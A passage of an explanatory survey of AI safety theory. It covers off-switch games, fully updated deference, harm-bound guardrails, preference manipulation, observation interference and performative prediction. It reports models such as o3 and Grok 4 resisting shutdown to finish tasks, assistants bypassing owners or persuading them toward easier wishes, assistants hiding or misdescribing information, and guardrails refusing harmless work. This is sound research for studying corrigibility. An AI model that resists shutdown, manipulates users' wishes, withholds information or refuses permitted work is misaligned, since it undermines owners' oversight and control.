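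*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It models an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise their own payoff, an assumption that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticises as unrealistic. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead assumes that people can check only a limited number of actions, and studies when to use their attention without trying to infer what they want.

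### Fully updated deference

A stronger objection is that an AI might be able to find out what people want without asking them. The assistant could disable its off switch, read the owner's messages for a month, and then decide. If it learned everything about what the owner wants this way, the plan would be worth 8 at the start, as much as asking an owner who never errs and more than the 7.3 from asking one who errs 5% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. An AI that is good at learning from other sources needs the owner's answer less, and if it expects to learn a lot later, it has a reason to stay switched on until then.

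Eventually the AI will have gathered all the evidence it can get. By the averaging argument, any remaining uncertainty then has no effect on its behaviour, so it acts like a machine with a fixed objective. If that objective is wrong, the AI will resist people who try to switch it off, which the uncertainty was supposed to prevent. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

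Designers could try to avoid this problem by making the AI believe that it can learn nothing more from people. But then the AI would learn nothing about its objective from someone pressing the off switch, so it would have no reason to let them.

Defenders of assistance games have a good reply. If the AI's hypotheses include what the owner really wants, and it learns correctly, then the fully updated AI knows the owner's wishes and declines to stop only when stopping would be worse for the owner. On this view, the objection works only if the AI's prior or its model of the human is wrong, so the problem is misspecification and has little to do with deference.

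The reply is correct, but it guarantees a working off switch only when the designers made no mistakes, and people want the switch mainly in case there is a mistake that nobody has noticed. It also raises the question of why anyone would put such a prior into a powerful agent when they could first let a harmless system do the learning and inspect its conclusions.

A more practical reply is that full updating may be a long way off. An AI may have much to learn from people for years, and researchers could use that time to improve their models of human error. This makes objective uncertainty a useful temporary protection. How long it would last depends on how quickly AI systems learn about people compared with how quickly researchers do.

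*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes the AI is already trying to satisfy a human's preferences, and that getting an AI to do this is a difficult open problem.

### Answers that might mislead

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small error rate can remove a robot's incentive to defer to a human. In an example adapted from Russell, a robot, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her lies between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since there is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel and its average value in that case is 45. An error rate above about 1.2% eliminates this advantage. Errors could occur because Rob mishears her answer, or because Alice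 lies or deceives herself about what she wants.

This seems to contradict the theorem that free information never has negative value, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared to their own result. Neth explains that an AI that learns can hear the answer and then choose what to do, whereas an AI that defers has to do what the answer says. If Alice errs 2% of the time, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem therefore guarantees that Rob will listen to Alice, but not that he will defer to her.

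Neth also argues that an AI might not value information. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. People may prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent sometimes avoids evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a real AI can only approximate it. If it assigns any probability to updating incorrectly, it does better in some situation by refusing free information. This argument does not show that such situations are common.

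Neth accepts that an AI with a reasonable prior should ignore a misleading "no", but points out that a good prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to write down as a good reward function. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to write such a function. In Neth's more worrying case, again adapted from Russell, an AI is quite confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, so it goes ahead without asking.

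Rob stops asking because Alice's average loss from an unwanted booking is only 5. An AI that recognised a permanently orange sky as a possible disaster would have a large L in the formula above and would ask even a rather unreliable public. It would act alone only if it was extremely confident that people wouldn't mind, or if it greatly underestimated how much they would mind. Neth's argument therefore rules out a guarantee that the AI will always defer, but it doesn't establish how often a well-designed AI would fail to defer. Neth sees no good reason to think that such failures would be extremely rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

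### When the AI knows something the owner doesn't

The off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. Russell is one of the paper's authors, and its main example happens to be about deleting files. The owner's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the owner knows which. The assistant has a piece of code for deleting the files, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

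| Owner's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. An owner with version 1.0 doesn't know whether the code is safe. The owner refuses because +3 and −5 average to −1. An owner with version 2.0 allows it because −1 and +5 average to 2. The average payoff over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

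The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The owner can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so an owner with version 1.0 refuses and one with version 2.0 accepts. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Under this policy, which is the best one available, the assistant bypasses the owner half the time, even though the owner is perfectly rational and the assistant wants only what is best for the owner.

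Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, some optimal policy has the AI always ask, even when there are facts that neither of them knows. They also prove that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can, counterintuitively, make it best for the AI to ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, an owner who can see only the first digit of the version number gets the best results from an assistant that always asks. If the owner can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. More communication can also reduce asking. In some games, letting the AI send one additional message turns an AI that always asks into one that almost never does.

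In all of these cases, the change raises the best achievable payoff or leaves it the same, so less asking may be good for the owner. Garber and colleagues respond that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, and that an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise an incomplete payoff is concerning. They leave open whether their examples resemble common situations, and they assume a rational human, free feedback and a single round of play.

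They also prove that an AI able to communicate everything it has observed can always ask without loss. The archive assistant could do this by attaching the old log entry to its question and saying that it cannot reach the second machine. An AI that has read a million documents couldn't pass them all on, so the owner could consider only what its summary included.

### Owners who cannot choose

Some owners answer inconsistently because the options are hard to compare. An owner torn between keeping personnel files for accountability and deleting them for privacy might approve the deletion on Monday and refuse it on Thursday. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the AI. This apparent irrationality raises ε in the formula above and gives the assistant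 a reason to stop asking, although the owner made no mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) traces such cases to the limits of human reasoning or to a person having several utility functions at once.

The same problem affects the comparisons that companies collect to train language models, because raters usually have to pick one of two answers even when they can't compare them. The paper proposes letting the AI represent incomplete preferences, in which neither option is better and the two are not equal either. It also proves that, when people are only partly rational, an AI will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want. A system that outputs a single best guess, as standard neural networks do, doesn't meet this condition.

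Even so, the paper's design does not rely on uncertainty alone to make an AI accept shutdown. It builds on a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that an agent which prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that useful agents will often have a preference one way or the other. The design gives the instruction to shut down lexical priority, meaning that the AI first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. With an ordinary penalty of 1,000 for disobeying, a task worth 2,000 would justify disobedience, but under lexical priority no task would.

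*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of utilities to give a related guarantee for a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that can make an agent with any goal accept changes to that goal. These proposals don't need the AI to be uncertain about human preferences, so they avoid the problem of fully updated deference. But an AI that gives shutdown absolute priority will also obey a mistaken or malicious order to stop, whatever the consequences. Such a priority may also be difficult to install because, according to the lexical-priority paper, a preference for shutdown that depends on the instruction is simple to describe but hard to learn from data about people's choices.

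### A limit on the probability of harm

Asking doesn't help much if the owner doesn't know the answer either. If the AI is unsure whether somebody wiped the second machine, the owner's "go ahead" may be a guess. A guardrail can block an action without relying on anyone's answer, but it needs an estimate of harm to compare with its threshold.

Averaging the probability of harm over all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, can underestimate the danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If only that member predicts harm, the others will outvote them. A guarantee therefore has to account for the most worried member, with some allowance for how plausible that member's theory is.

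They derive a harm bound, an upper limit on the true probability of harm. Let D be the data, T* the true theory, and h(T) the probability of harm under theory T.

The derivation starts from the fact that evidence rarely turns strongly against the truth. If T* generated the data, the quantity 1 / P(T* | D) does not increase on average as more data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that never makes money on average. If such a share had more than a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting price, an investor could buy it, sell at that price and make an average profit, which is a contradiction. In general, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior:

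P(T* | D) ≥ δ × P(T*)

Multiplying and dividing the true probability of harm by P(T* | D), and then applying this inequality, gives:

h(T*) = P(T* | D) × h(T*) / P(T* | D) ≤ P(T* | D) × h(T*) / (δ × P(T*))

Nobody knows which theory is T*, but its product of posterior and harm can't be larger than the largest such product among all the theories. The bound is therefore:

h(T*) ≤ max over T of [P(T | D) × h(T)] / (δ × P(T*))

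In the archive example, suppose there are two theories with equal priors, and the evidence strongly favours the one in which a copy exists:

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy exists | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| No copy exists | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, about 1.1%. For δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 20%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would approve the deletion if it used the average and block it if it used the bound. For the bound to meet the threshold, the posterior for "no copy exists" would have to fall to 0.25%.

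The 20% is a bound, not an estimate of the true probability, which is either 0.1% or 100%. If no copy exists, harm is certain and the bound is wrong. This is one of the unlucky cases that δ covers, because the evidence has reduced the true theory's probability from 50% to 1%. A designer who wanted the bound to hold even then would have to set δ to 0.02, which raises the bound to 100%.

With more theories, the bound quickly becomes useless. If the true theory started with a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.1, dividing by δ × P(T*) multiplies the numerator by ten million, so the bound will usually be far above 100%. Designers also don't know which theory is true, so they have to assume a minimum for its prior.

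Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a sharper bound. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(T*), the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts, so it can never exceed 100%.

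In the archive example, the theorem requires α to be below 0.05 when δ = 0.1. At α = 0.04, the theory "no copy exists" is excluded from the set, the bound is 0.1%, and the guardrail approves the deletion. At α = 0.01, the theory is included, the bound is 100%, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. The theorem allows both settings, so whoever chooses α decides whether the deletion goes ahead.

### The exploding slot machine

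Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten random yes-or-no features. An arm's average reward is the number of its "yes" features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible lists, updates after each pull, and tends to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

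If a single reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the limit at about the average reward that the best arm can be expected to have, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. They intended this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and it also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes with different thresholds and compared four guardrails:

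- one that knows the true theory and uses the true probability of an explosion;
- one that uses the average over the posterior;
- one that uses the sharper bound, with various values of α;
- one that uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm, which has a guarantee only for independent data and a large enough sample.

The guardrail that knew the true theory almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds. At a threshold of 10% it allowed many, because small risks add up over an episode. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, about 93% of episodes would end in one. The average-based guardrail had no explosions at low thresholds, but at higher ones it had many and generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.

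The results for the sharper bound depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on the single theory was about as cautious as the sharper bound with a low α.

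A separate test, in which the agent chose arms at random, measured how often the sharper bound was at least as high as the true risk. When α was large, this happened more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually made the bound too low, which is the error a guardrail most needs to avoid.

The experiment confirms that a strict enough bound prevents harm, but it doesn't show that a bound is better than an average at the same level of usefulness. The conditions were also favourable, since the true list was always among the hypotheses and there were few enough hypotheses to do the calculations exactly.

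### What refusal costs

In the archive example, deletion has a 98.9% chance of gaining 10 and a 1.1% chance of losing 30. If the guardrail blocks 100 such deletions, the owner misses gains of about 989 to avoid losses of about 33. Blocking would be worthwhile only if each bad deletion lost more than about 900. A threshold on probability alone doesn't account for these amounts, so it makes sense only if the designers limit "harm" to events bad enough to justify many unnecessary refusals, such as a pathogen release. Losing the owner's archive might not qualify as harm in this sense.

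A guardrail can stay too cautious even as evidence accumulates. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories can fit any amount of past data and still predict that a harmless action will cause harm. One such theory might be that deletions are safe until next Tuesday and disastrous afterwards. They list limiting this overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour for the AI to learn from.

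Refusal can also cause harm directly. Suppose the full disk has a 30% chance of stopping the firm's payment system tonight. A guardrail that checks only the deletion will block it because of the 20% bound, and the payments may fail. If the guardrail also checked the option of doing nothing, both options would exceed the 5% threshold, and the rule would permit neither. Somebody would have to decide which harm is worse, and that depends on what the owner values.

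Somebody also has to choose the threshold, δ, the minimum prior and the definition of harm. A company that sells guardrails will get the blame for a lost archive but probably not for a cluttered disk, so it has a reason to set the threshold low, while a customer paying for finished work has a reason to raise it. An assistance game has no threshold, because the gain of 10 and the loss of 30 already determine when asking is worthwhile. But a designer has to supply the prior over those numbers, and a customer or regulator would find it harder to inspect a prior over millions of possible wishes than a single threshold.

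### How current models respond to a shutdown instruction

Existing language models provide some evidence about deference, though neither programme designed them. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

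Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task lowered its rate only to 67%, but telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%. System prompts, which hold the developer's standing instructions, are supposed to take precedence over user messages. Yet Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted more often when the instruction appeared in the system prompt than in the user's message.

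Thorstad advises caution because the task was arithmetic and involved no serious harm, the evidence comes from a single task in a single study, and one model accounted for most of the persistent resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, or by telling the models that a more capable system would replace them. These results suggest that much of the behaviour came from conflicting instructions, since the models were told to finish the problems and also warned about shutdown. But people often give conflicting instructions, and a model that responds by finishing its task is a risk when the task is dangerous.

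The study tests neither design. Its models don't keep an explicit probability distribution over what the user wants, and they aren't predictors trained without rewards for outcomes. The researchers also didn't measure whether a model asks before acting when it is unsure what the user wants. An assistance-game agent given both instructions would treat the conflict as a reason to ask which one mattered more, so a direct test would have to give the models a reason for doubt and someone to ask.

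## Incentives to change what people want or believe

In the assistance game, θ is fixed, and the assistant cannot change it. Real owners change their minds, sometimes because of what their software shows them. An assistant that can affect the owner's wishes can score well either by giving the owner what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

### An easier wish to serve

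Suppose the owner wants the firm's old archive kept and properly indexed. Indexing is slow work, and the result is worth 6 to the owner. The assistant could instead spend some weeks showing the owner storage bills and articles in praise of a clean start, until the owner would rather have an empty disk. Deleting the files is then worth 10 to the persuaded owner, although the owner would have put it at −30 before the campaign began. With some further invented values, the two versions of the owner might judge the options like this:

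| What the assistant does | Judged by the present owner | Judged by the persuaded owner |
|---|---|---|
| Index the archive | 6 | −1 |
| Persuade the owner, then delete the archive | −30 | 10 |
| Compress the files | 3 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant's score depends on the owner's wishes at the end, indexing the archive scores 6, while persuading the owner and deleting the files scores 10, so the assistant persuades the owner and deletes the files. If its score depends on the owner's wishes at the start, persuading and deleting scores −30, so it indexes the archive.

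Scoring by the owner's present wish goes wrong if the owner later has a real change of heart, although it looks safer. Suppose that in March, after long thought and with no prompting from the assistant, the owner decides the firm should stop looking backwards and asks for the archive to be deleted. Deletion still lowers the score by 30 under the original wishes, so the assistant refuses. If it needed the owner's cooperation to finish the index, it would also have a reason to talk the owner back into the old opinion.

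Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal setting for this problem. Russell is one of the authors, and the paper takes up a warning from his book *Human Compatible*: an AI that simply optimises the satisfaction of people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. The setting, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has these components:

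- a set S of states of the world and a set A of actions for the AI;
- a set Θ of cognitive states, where each θ covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ.

The rule for θ′ depends on the AI's action a, so the AI can change the person who judges it. The same event can also have different values under different θ. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

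Under one definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every optimal policy makes the person's wishes develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing.

In the main example, Bob can be in one of two cognitive states. In his natural state, he rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If the AI's score is the sum of his ratings at each moment, the second exposure cancels the first, and from the third onwards the AI gains by having converted him.

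### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a fault:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, at each moment | It pays to change the person early and collect better ratings later |
| Final reward | The person's, at the end | Objections from earlier selves count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's, at the start | It can lock in old wishes, or make the later person miserable |
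| Natural shifts reward | The judgement the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's, at each moment, but the AI may not alter how the wishes develop | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person's, one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system is less capable |
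| Privileged reward | One judgement that the designers declare correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

An AI that maximizes initial reward can still change a person's wishes, even though it ignores those changes when choosing what to do. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. The AI encourages him to become one. He then comes to hate being a poet, with a reward of −10 for each step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

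Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the 6 and the 10 are monthly values and persuading the owner subtracts 20 once, for lost time and irritation. The higher monthly value makes up for this after five months, so an assistant will persuade the owner if it plans a year ahead but not if it plans only three months ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds anything achievable without it, an AI scored in real time will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. But short horizons cause a different problem. Clickbait raises a reader's interest today and erodes their trust later, so a recommender system that looks only one step ahead always serves it, while one that looks further ahead may stop.

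ParetoUD is the most original of the eight. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as the AI doing nothing under every θ the person could reach. The AI then chooses a qualifying policy for which no other qualifying policy is at least as good under every θ and better under at least one. In the archive example, deletion fails because the present owner objects, and indexing fails because the persuaded owner would object. Compressing the files is the only active option left. The result is defensible, but it is odd that a version of the owner who would exist only if the assistant ran a persuasion campaign can veto what the actual owner asked for.

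Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. It also limits how much objective uncertainty can help, because an assistance-game agent that learned perfectly would know what the owner wants now and what the owner would want after persuasion, but would still need to be told which to serve. Treating that choice as one more uncertainty doesn't help much, because nothing the agent could observe about the owner would reveal the right weight, w, to give the persuaded owner's judgement. The assistant in the example indexes the archive if w is below 0.5, compresses it if w is between 0.5 and about 0.8, and persuades the owner if w is higher.

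Some existing systems resemble the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward. The usual chatbot training on human ratings comes closest to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them, so flattery or a confident tone can earn a good rating. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches depend on simplifications, and their examples are small constructed cases with no human data. The examples show that each objective can fail but provide little evidence of how often a deployed assistant would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a settled theory of whose wishes count.

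### Hiding things for the owner's benefit

An assistant that can't change θ can still change what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld, Russell and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a model where the human's reward is fixed and each player sees only part of the world. An assistant interferes with observations when it picks an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

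An assistant that shares the human's reward often has an incentive to be open. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant switches logging on, the human runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log will show when it has failed.

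Emmons and colleagues nevertheless found three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere. One is to pass on what it knows. For example, a person may be looking at a list of ten versions of a program when only the assistant can tell which are compatible with the rest of the system. If the assistant can't send a message, its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Another is to find out what the person wants. Someone choosing between two similar machines reveals little about their preferences, so the assistant may misdescribe one machine to make the choice more revealing, then use what it learns when it later chooses on the person's behalf.

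The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows which option is better and by how much. A summary shows only which is better, so a person who reads it values the better option at the average, 4. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, a person who reads the manual picks the better option 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average payoff of about 3.86. A person who reads the summary picks it 98% of the time, for an average payoff of about 3.93. The assistant therefore gains slightly by withholding the manual.

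In a simulation with five products, each product's value was the sum of one number that the human could see and one that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products before the human chose. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four products, which meant it made the choice itself. With a more reliable human, hiding too many products made less use of what the human knew. An assistant without private information gained nothing by hiding products, and the more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding them. No real people took part, and the simulated human didn't change tactics when it found products missing.

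Good enough communication removes the first two reasons. If the assistant can freely tell the human everything it knows, in a form the human understands, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference to convey information. If the human can also tell the assistant what they want, the assistant doesn't need to set up choices that reveal it. Emmons and colleagues doubt that communication is ever that good in practice. The third reason can persist even when neither player has any private information.

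They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who knows that the list leaves out incompatible versions learns more from it than from the full list, but someone who doesn't may conclude that the missing versions were never released.

### Teaching and manipulation

A rule that forbids an AI to influence people would also forbid it to teach. Tutoring programs and therapy chatbots are meant to influence people, and an assistant that finds a working second copy of the archive should change the owner's mind about keeping the first.

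Carroll and colleagues point out that their mathematics can't distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence. Bob's numbers could equally describe a child who hates piano lessons but, after a term of them, would hate to stop, and most people would judge the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions rate the change from one θ to another, so that a person could object to becoming someone who approves of the change, but they leave this for future work.

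Part of the difficulty comes from putting beliefs and wishes into a single θ. An owner who learns of the second copy has gained a fact but still wants the files to survive. Assistants can often help in this way, without changing what the owner ultimately wants. Emmons and colleagues' point about known policies suggests also checking whether the influence would still work if the person knew exactly how the assistant chose what to show them. Demonstrating that the second copy opens correctly passes this check. Selecting gloomy articles about storage costs probably fails, because an owner who knew why they were selected would discount them.

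The check isn't sufficient, because people click on clickbait that they recognise as clickbait. It would also be hard to apply during training, because the developer sees only that the owner ended up satisfied. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which optimising language models for human feedback taught them to mislead people. For products, they suggest showing users when an assistant has withheld something and letting them override it.

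### A forecast that can make itself true

A Predictor without a goal has no incentive to persuade anyone, but people still act on its answers. Researchers call it performative prediction when making a prediction changes the thing predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. Such a prediction can make itself true, or it can make itself false, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to avoid the road.

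Consider a bank whose depositors all read the same forecast. If they expect it to fail, they withdraw their money, and a bank that must pay everyone at once does fail. Let g(q) be the probability that the bank fails after the system announces a probability of q. Suppose it works out as follows:

| Announced probability of failure | Resulting probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% |
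| 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% |
| No announcement | 20% |

A prediction that a bank will almost certainly survive would come true once announced, and so would a prediction that it will almost certainly fail. A prediction of a 50% chance of failure would also be accurate once announced, but this balance is unstable, because announcing a slightly higher chance would cause enough withdrawals to make failure more likely than announced.

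Forecasts of 5% and 95% are equally accurate here. A common score for forecasts is the average squared error, where lower is better. For a correct forecast of p it equals p(1 − p), which gives 0.0475 in both cases. If the panic made failure 99% likely instead, announcing 99% would score 0.0099. A system rewarded for its accuracy after publication would then do better by causing the bank to fail, because the outcome would be easier to predict. Under consequence-invariance, training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its published answers. This removes the incentive, but someone still has to decide which forecast the system announces.

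### Deciding what to announce

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat a published answer as an intervention. It must learn to estimate Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)), where Q̃ is the published answer and "do" means that somebody sets it to q from outside. If the Predictor treated the announcement as ordinary evidence, it might infer from an announced 95% that the system had seen terrible accounts, and raise its estimate of the bank's hidden losses. Under an intervention, the announcement can change the estimate of what depositors will do next but not the estimate of the accounts. Each row of the table is then a separate question with one correct answer given the data, so the Predictor has no choice to make among the rows.

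The table is hard to learn because each bank receives only one announcement. If the system announces 5%, nobody observes what would have happened if it had announced 95%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and including the results in the training data, but it is an open question whether the lessons would apply to a bank run.

Another approach is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. In the example this gives 20%, and the system can't use the answer to influence events, since the question assumes the answer has no effect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this assumption becomes false once somebody reads the answer. Depositors who read 20% mostly stay calm, and the bank fails 5% of the time. If the unread answer had been 60%, reading it would have raised the risk to 80%.

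A regulator who keeps the answer private can use the counterfactual question to learn how weak the bank is before anyone reacts, but the regulator will act on the answer too. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) deals with this by making forecasts conditional on the response. In its example, a forecaster makes one prediction of Covid-19 cases if policy makers impose social distancing and another if they don't. If the forecast affects cases only through that decision, each conditional forecast stays correct after publication. For the bank, a forecast conditional on a government guarantee of all deposits would meet this requirement if the guarantee stopped depositors from caring about forecasts, but a forecast conditional on no guarantee would not, because depositors would still pay attention to it.

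When the system does publish a single number, Bengio and colleagues want it to be self-consistent:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

The announced probability must be the one the Predictor would still give after allowing for the effect of announcing it. The bank example has three such probabilities. At least one always exists if the reaction to forecasts has no sudden jumps, as Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Simon showed in 1954. With a sudden jump, there may be none. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the announced chance of a jam is at least 50%, making the true chance 10%, and use it otherwise, making the true chance 90%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 40 percentage points. In such cases, the Scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest error.

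When several answers are self-consistent, the Scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that outsiders can audit. One criterion the designers propose, according to Heitzig, is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If a bank failure counts as harm, the Scaffold announces a 5% chance of failure, the depositors stay, and the bank probably survives.

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range. His rule is to report the smallest set of probabilities that reproduces itself, meaning that the probabilities that result when people adopt any part of the set are exactly the members of the set. Under some conditions on how people react, the smallest such interval runs from the probability with no announcement to the self-consistent answer people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the bank, the probability starts at 20% and leads to 5%, so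 the system reports "between 5% and 20%". The rule is fixed in advance and favors neither survival nor failure.

A small difference in the probability without an announcement can still change its answer a lot. At 49%, the report would be "between 5% and 49%", and at 51% it would be "between 51% and 95%". Heitzig also gives a variant that includes every self-consistent answer, which for this bank would run from 5% to 95% and give the depositors very little information. The proposal is theoretical, and he accepts that it doesn't quite fit a Scaffold that publishes one output.

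### Influence that remains without a goal

People may adapt to predictions that nobody designed to influence them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choices using a fixed, undisclosed policy. The AI learned nothing during the task, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The increase came from cases where it consistently predicted that people would take both boxes. Participants' own estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58%. The paper attributes the improvement to people adjusting to the predictions, and notes that an observer could mistake this for the AI getting better.

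An honest Predictor could have the same kind of effect by accident. In Bengio and colleagues' example of the point on a number line, every forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. An arbitrary error within that range, perhaps left over from the network's random starting values, would therefore go undetected and push the point in one direction as long as the system ran. Consequence-invariance prevents training from selecting such a push for its effects, but training can still fail to remove one.

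The audited rule influences people by design. Announcing a 5% chance of failure because failure is harmful may be the right decision for a sound bank. If the bank is insolvent and its managers are hiding the losses, a calming forecast may keep people's savings in it until the eventual failure is larger. If the definition of harm covers only failures this month, the criterion gives the same answer in both cases. Here the people who wrote the criterion are steering depositors. An auditor can read the criterion and object, but depositors will probably never see it.

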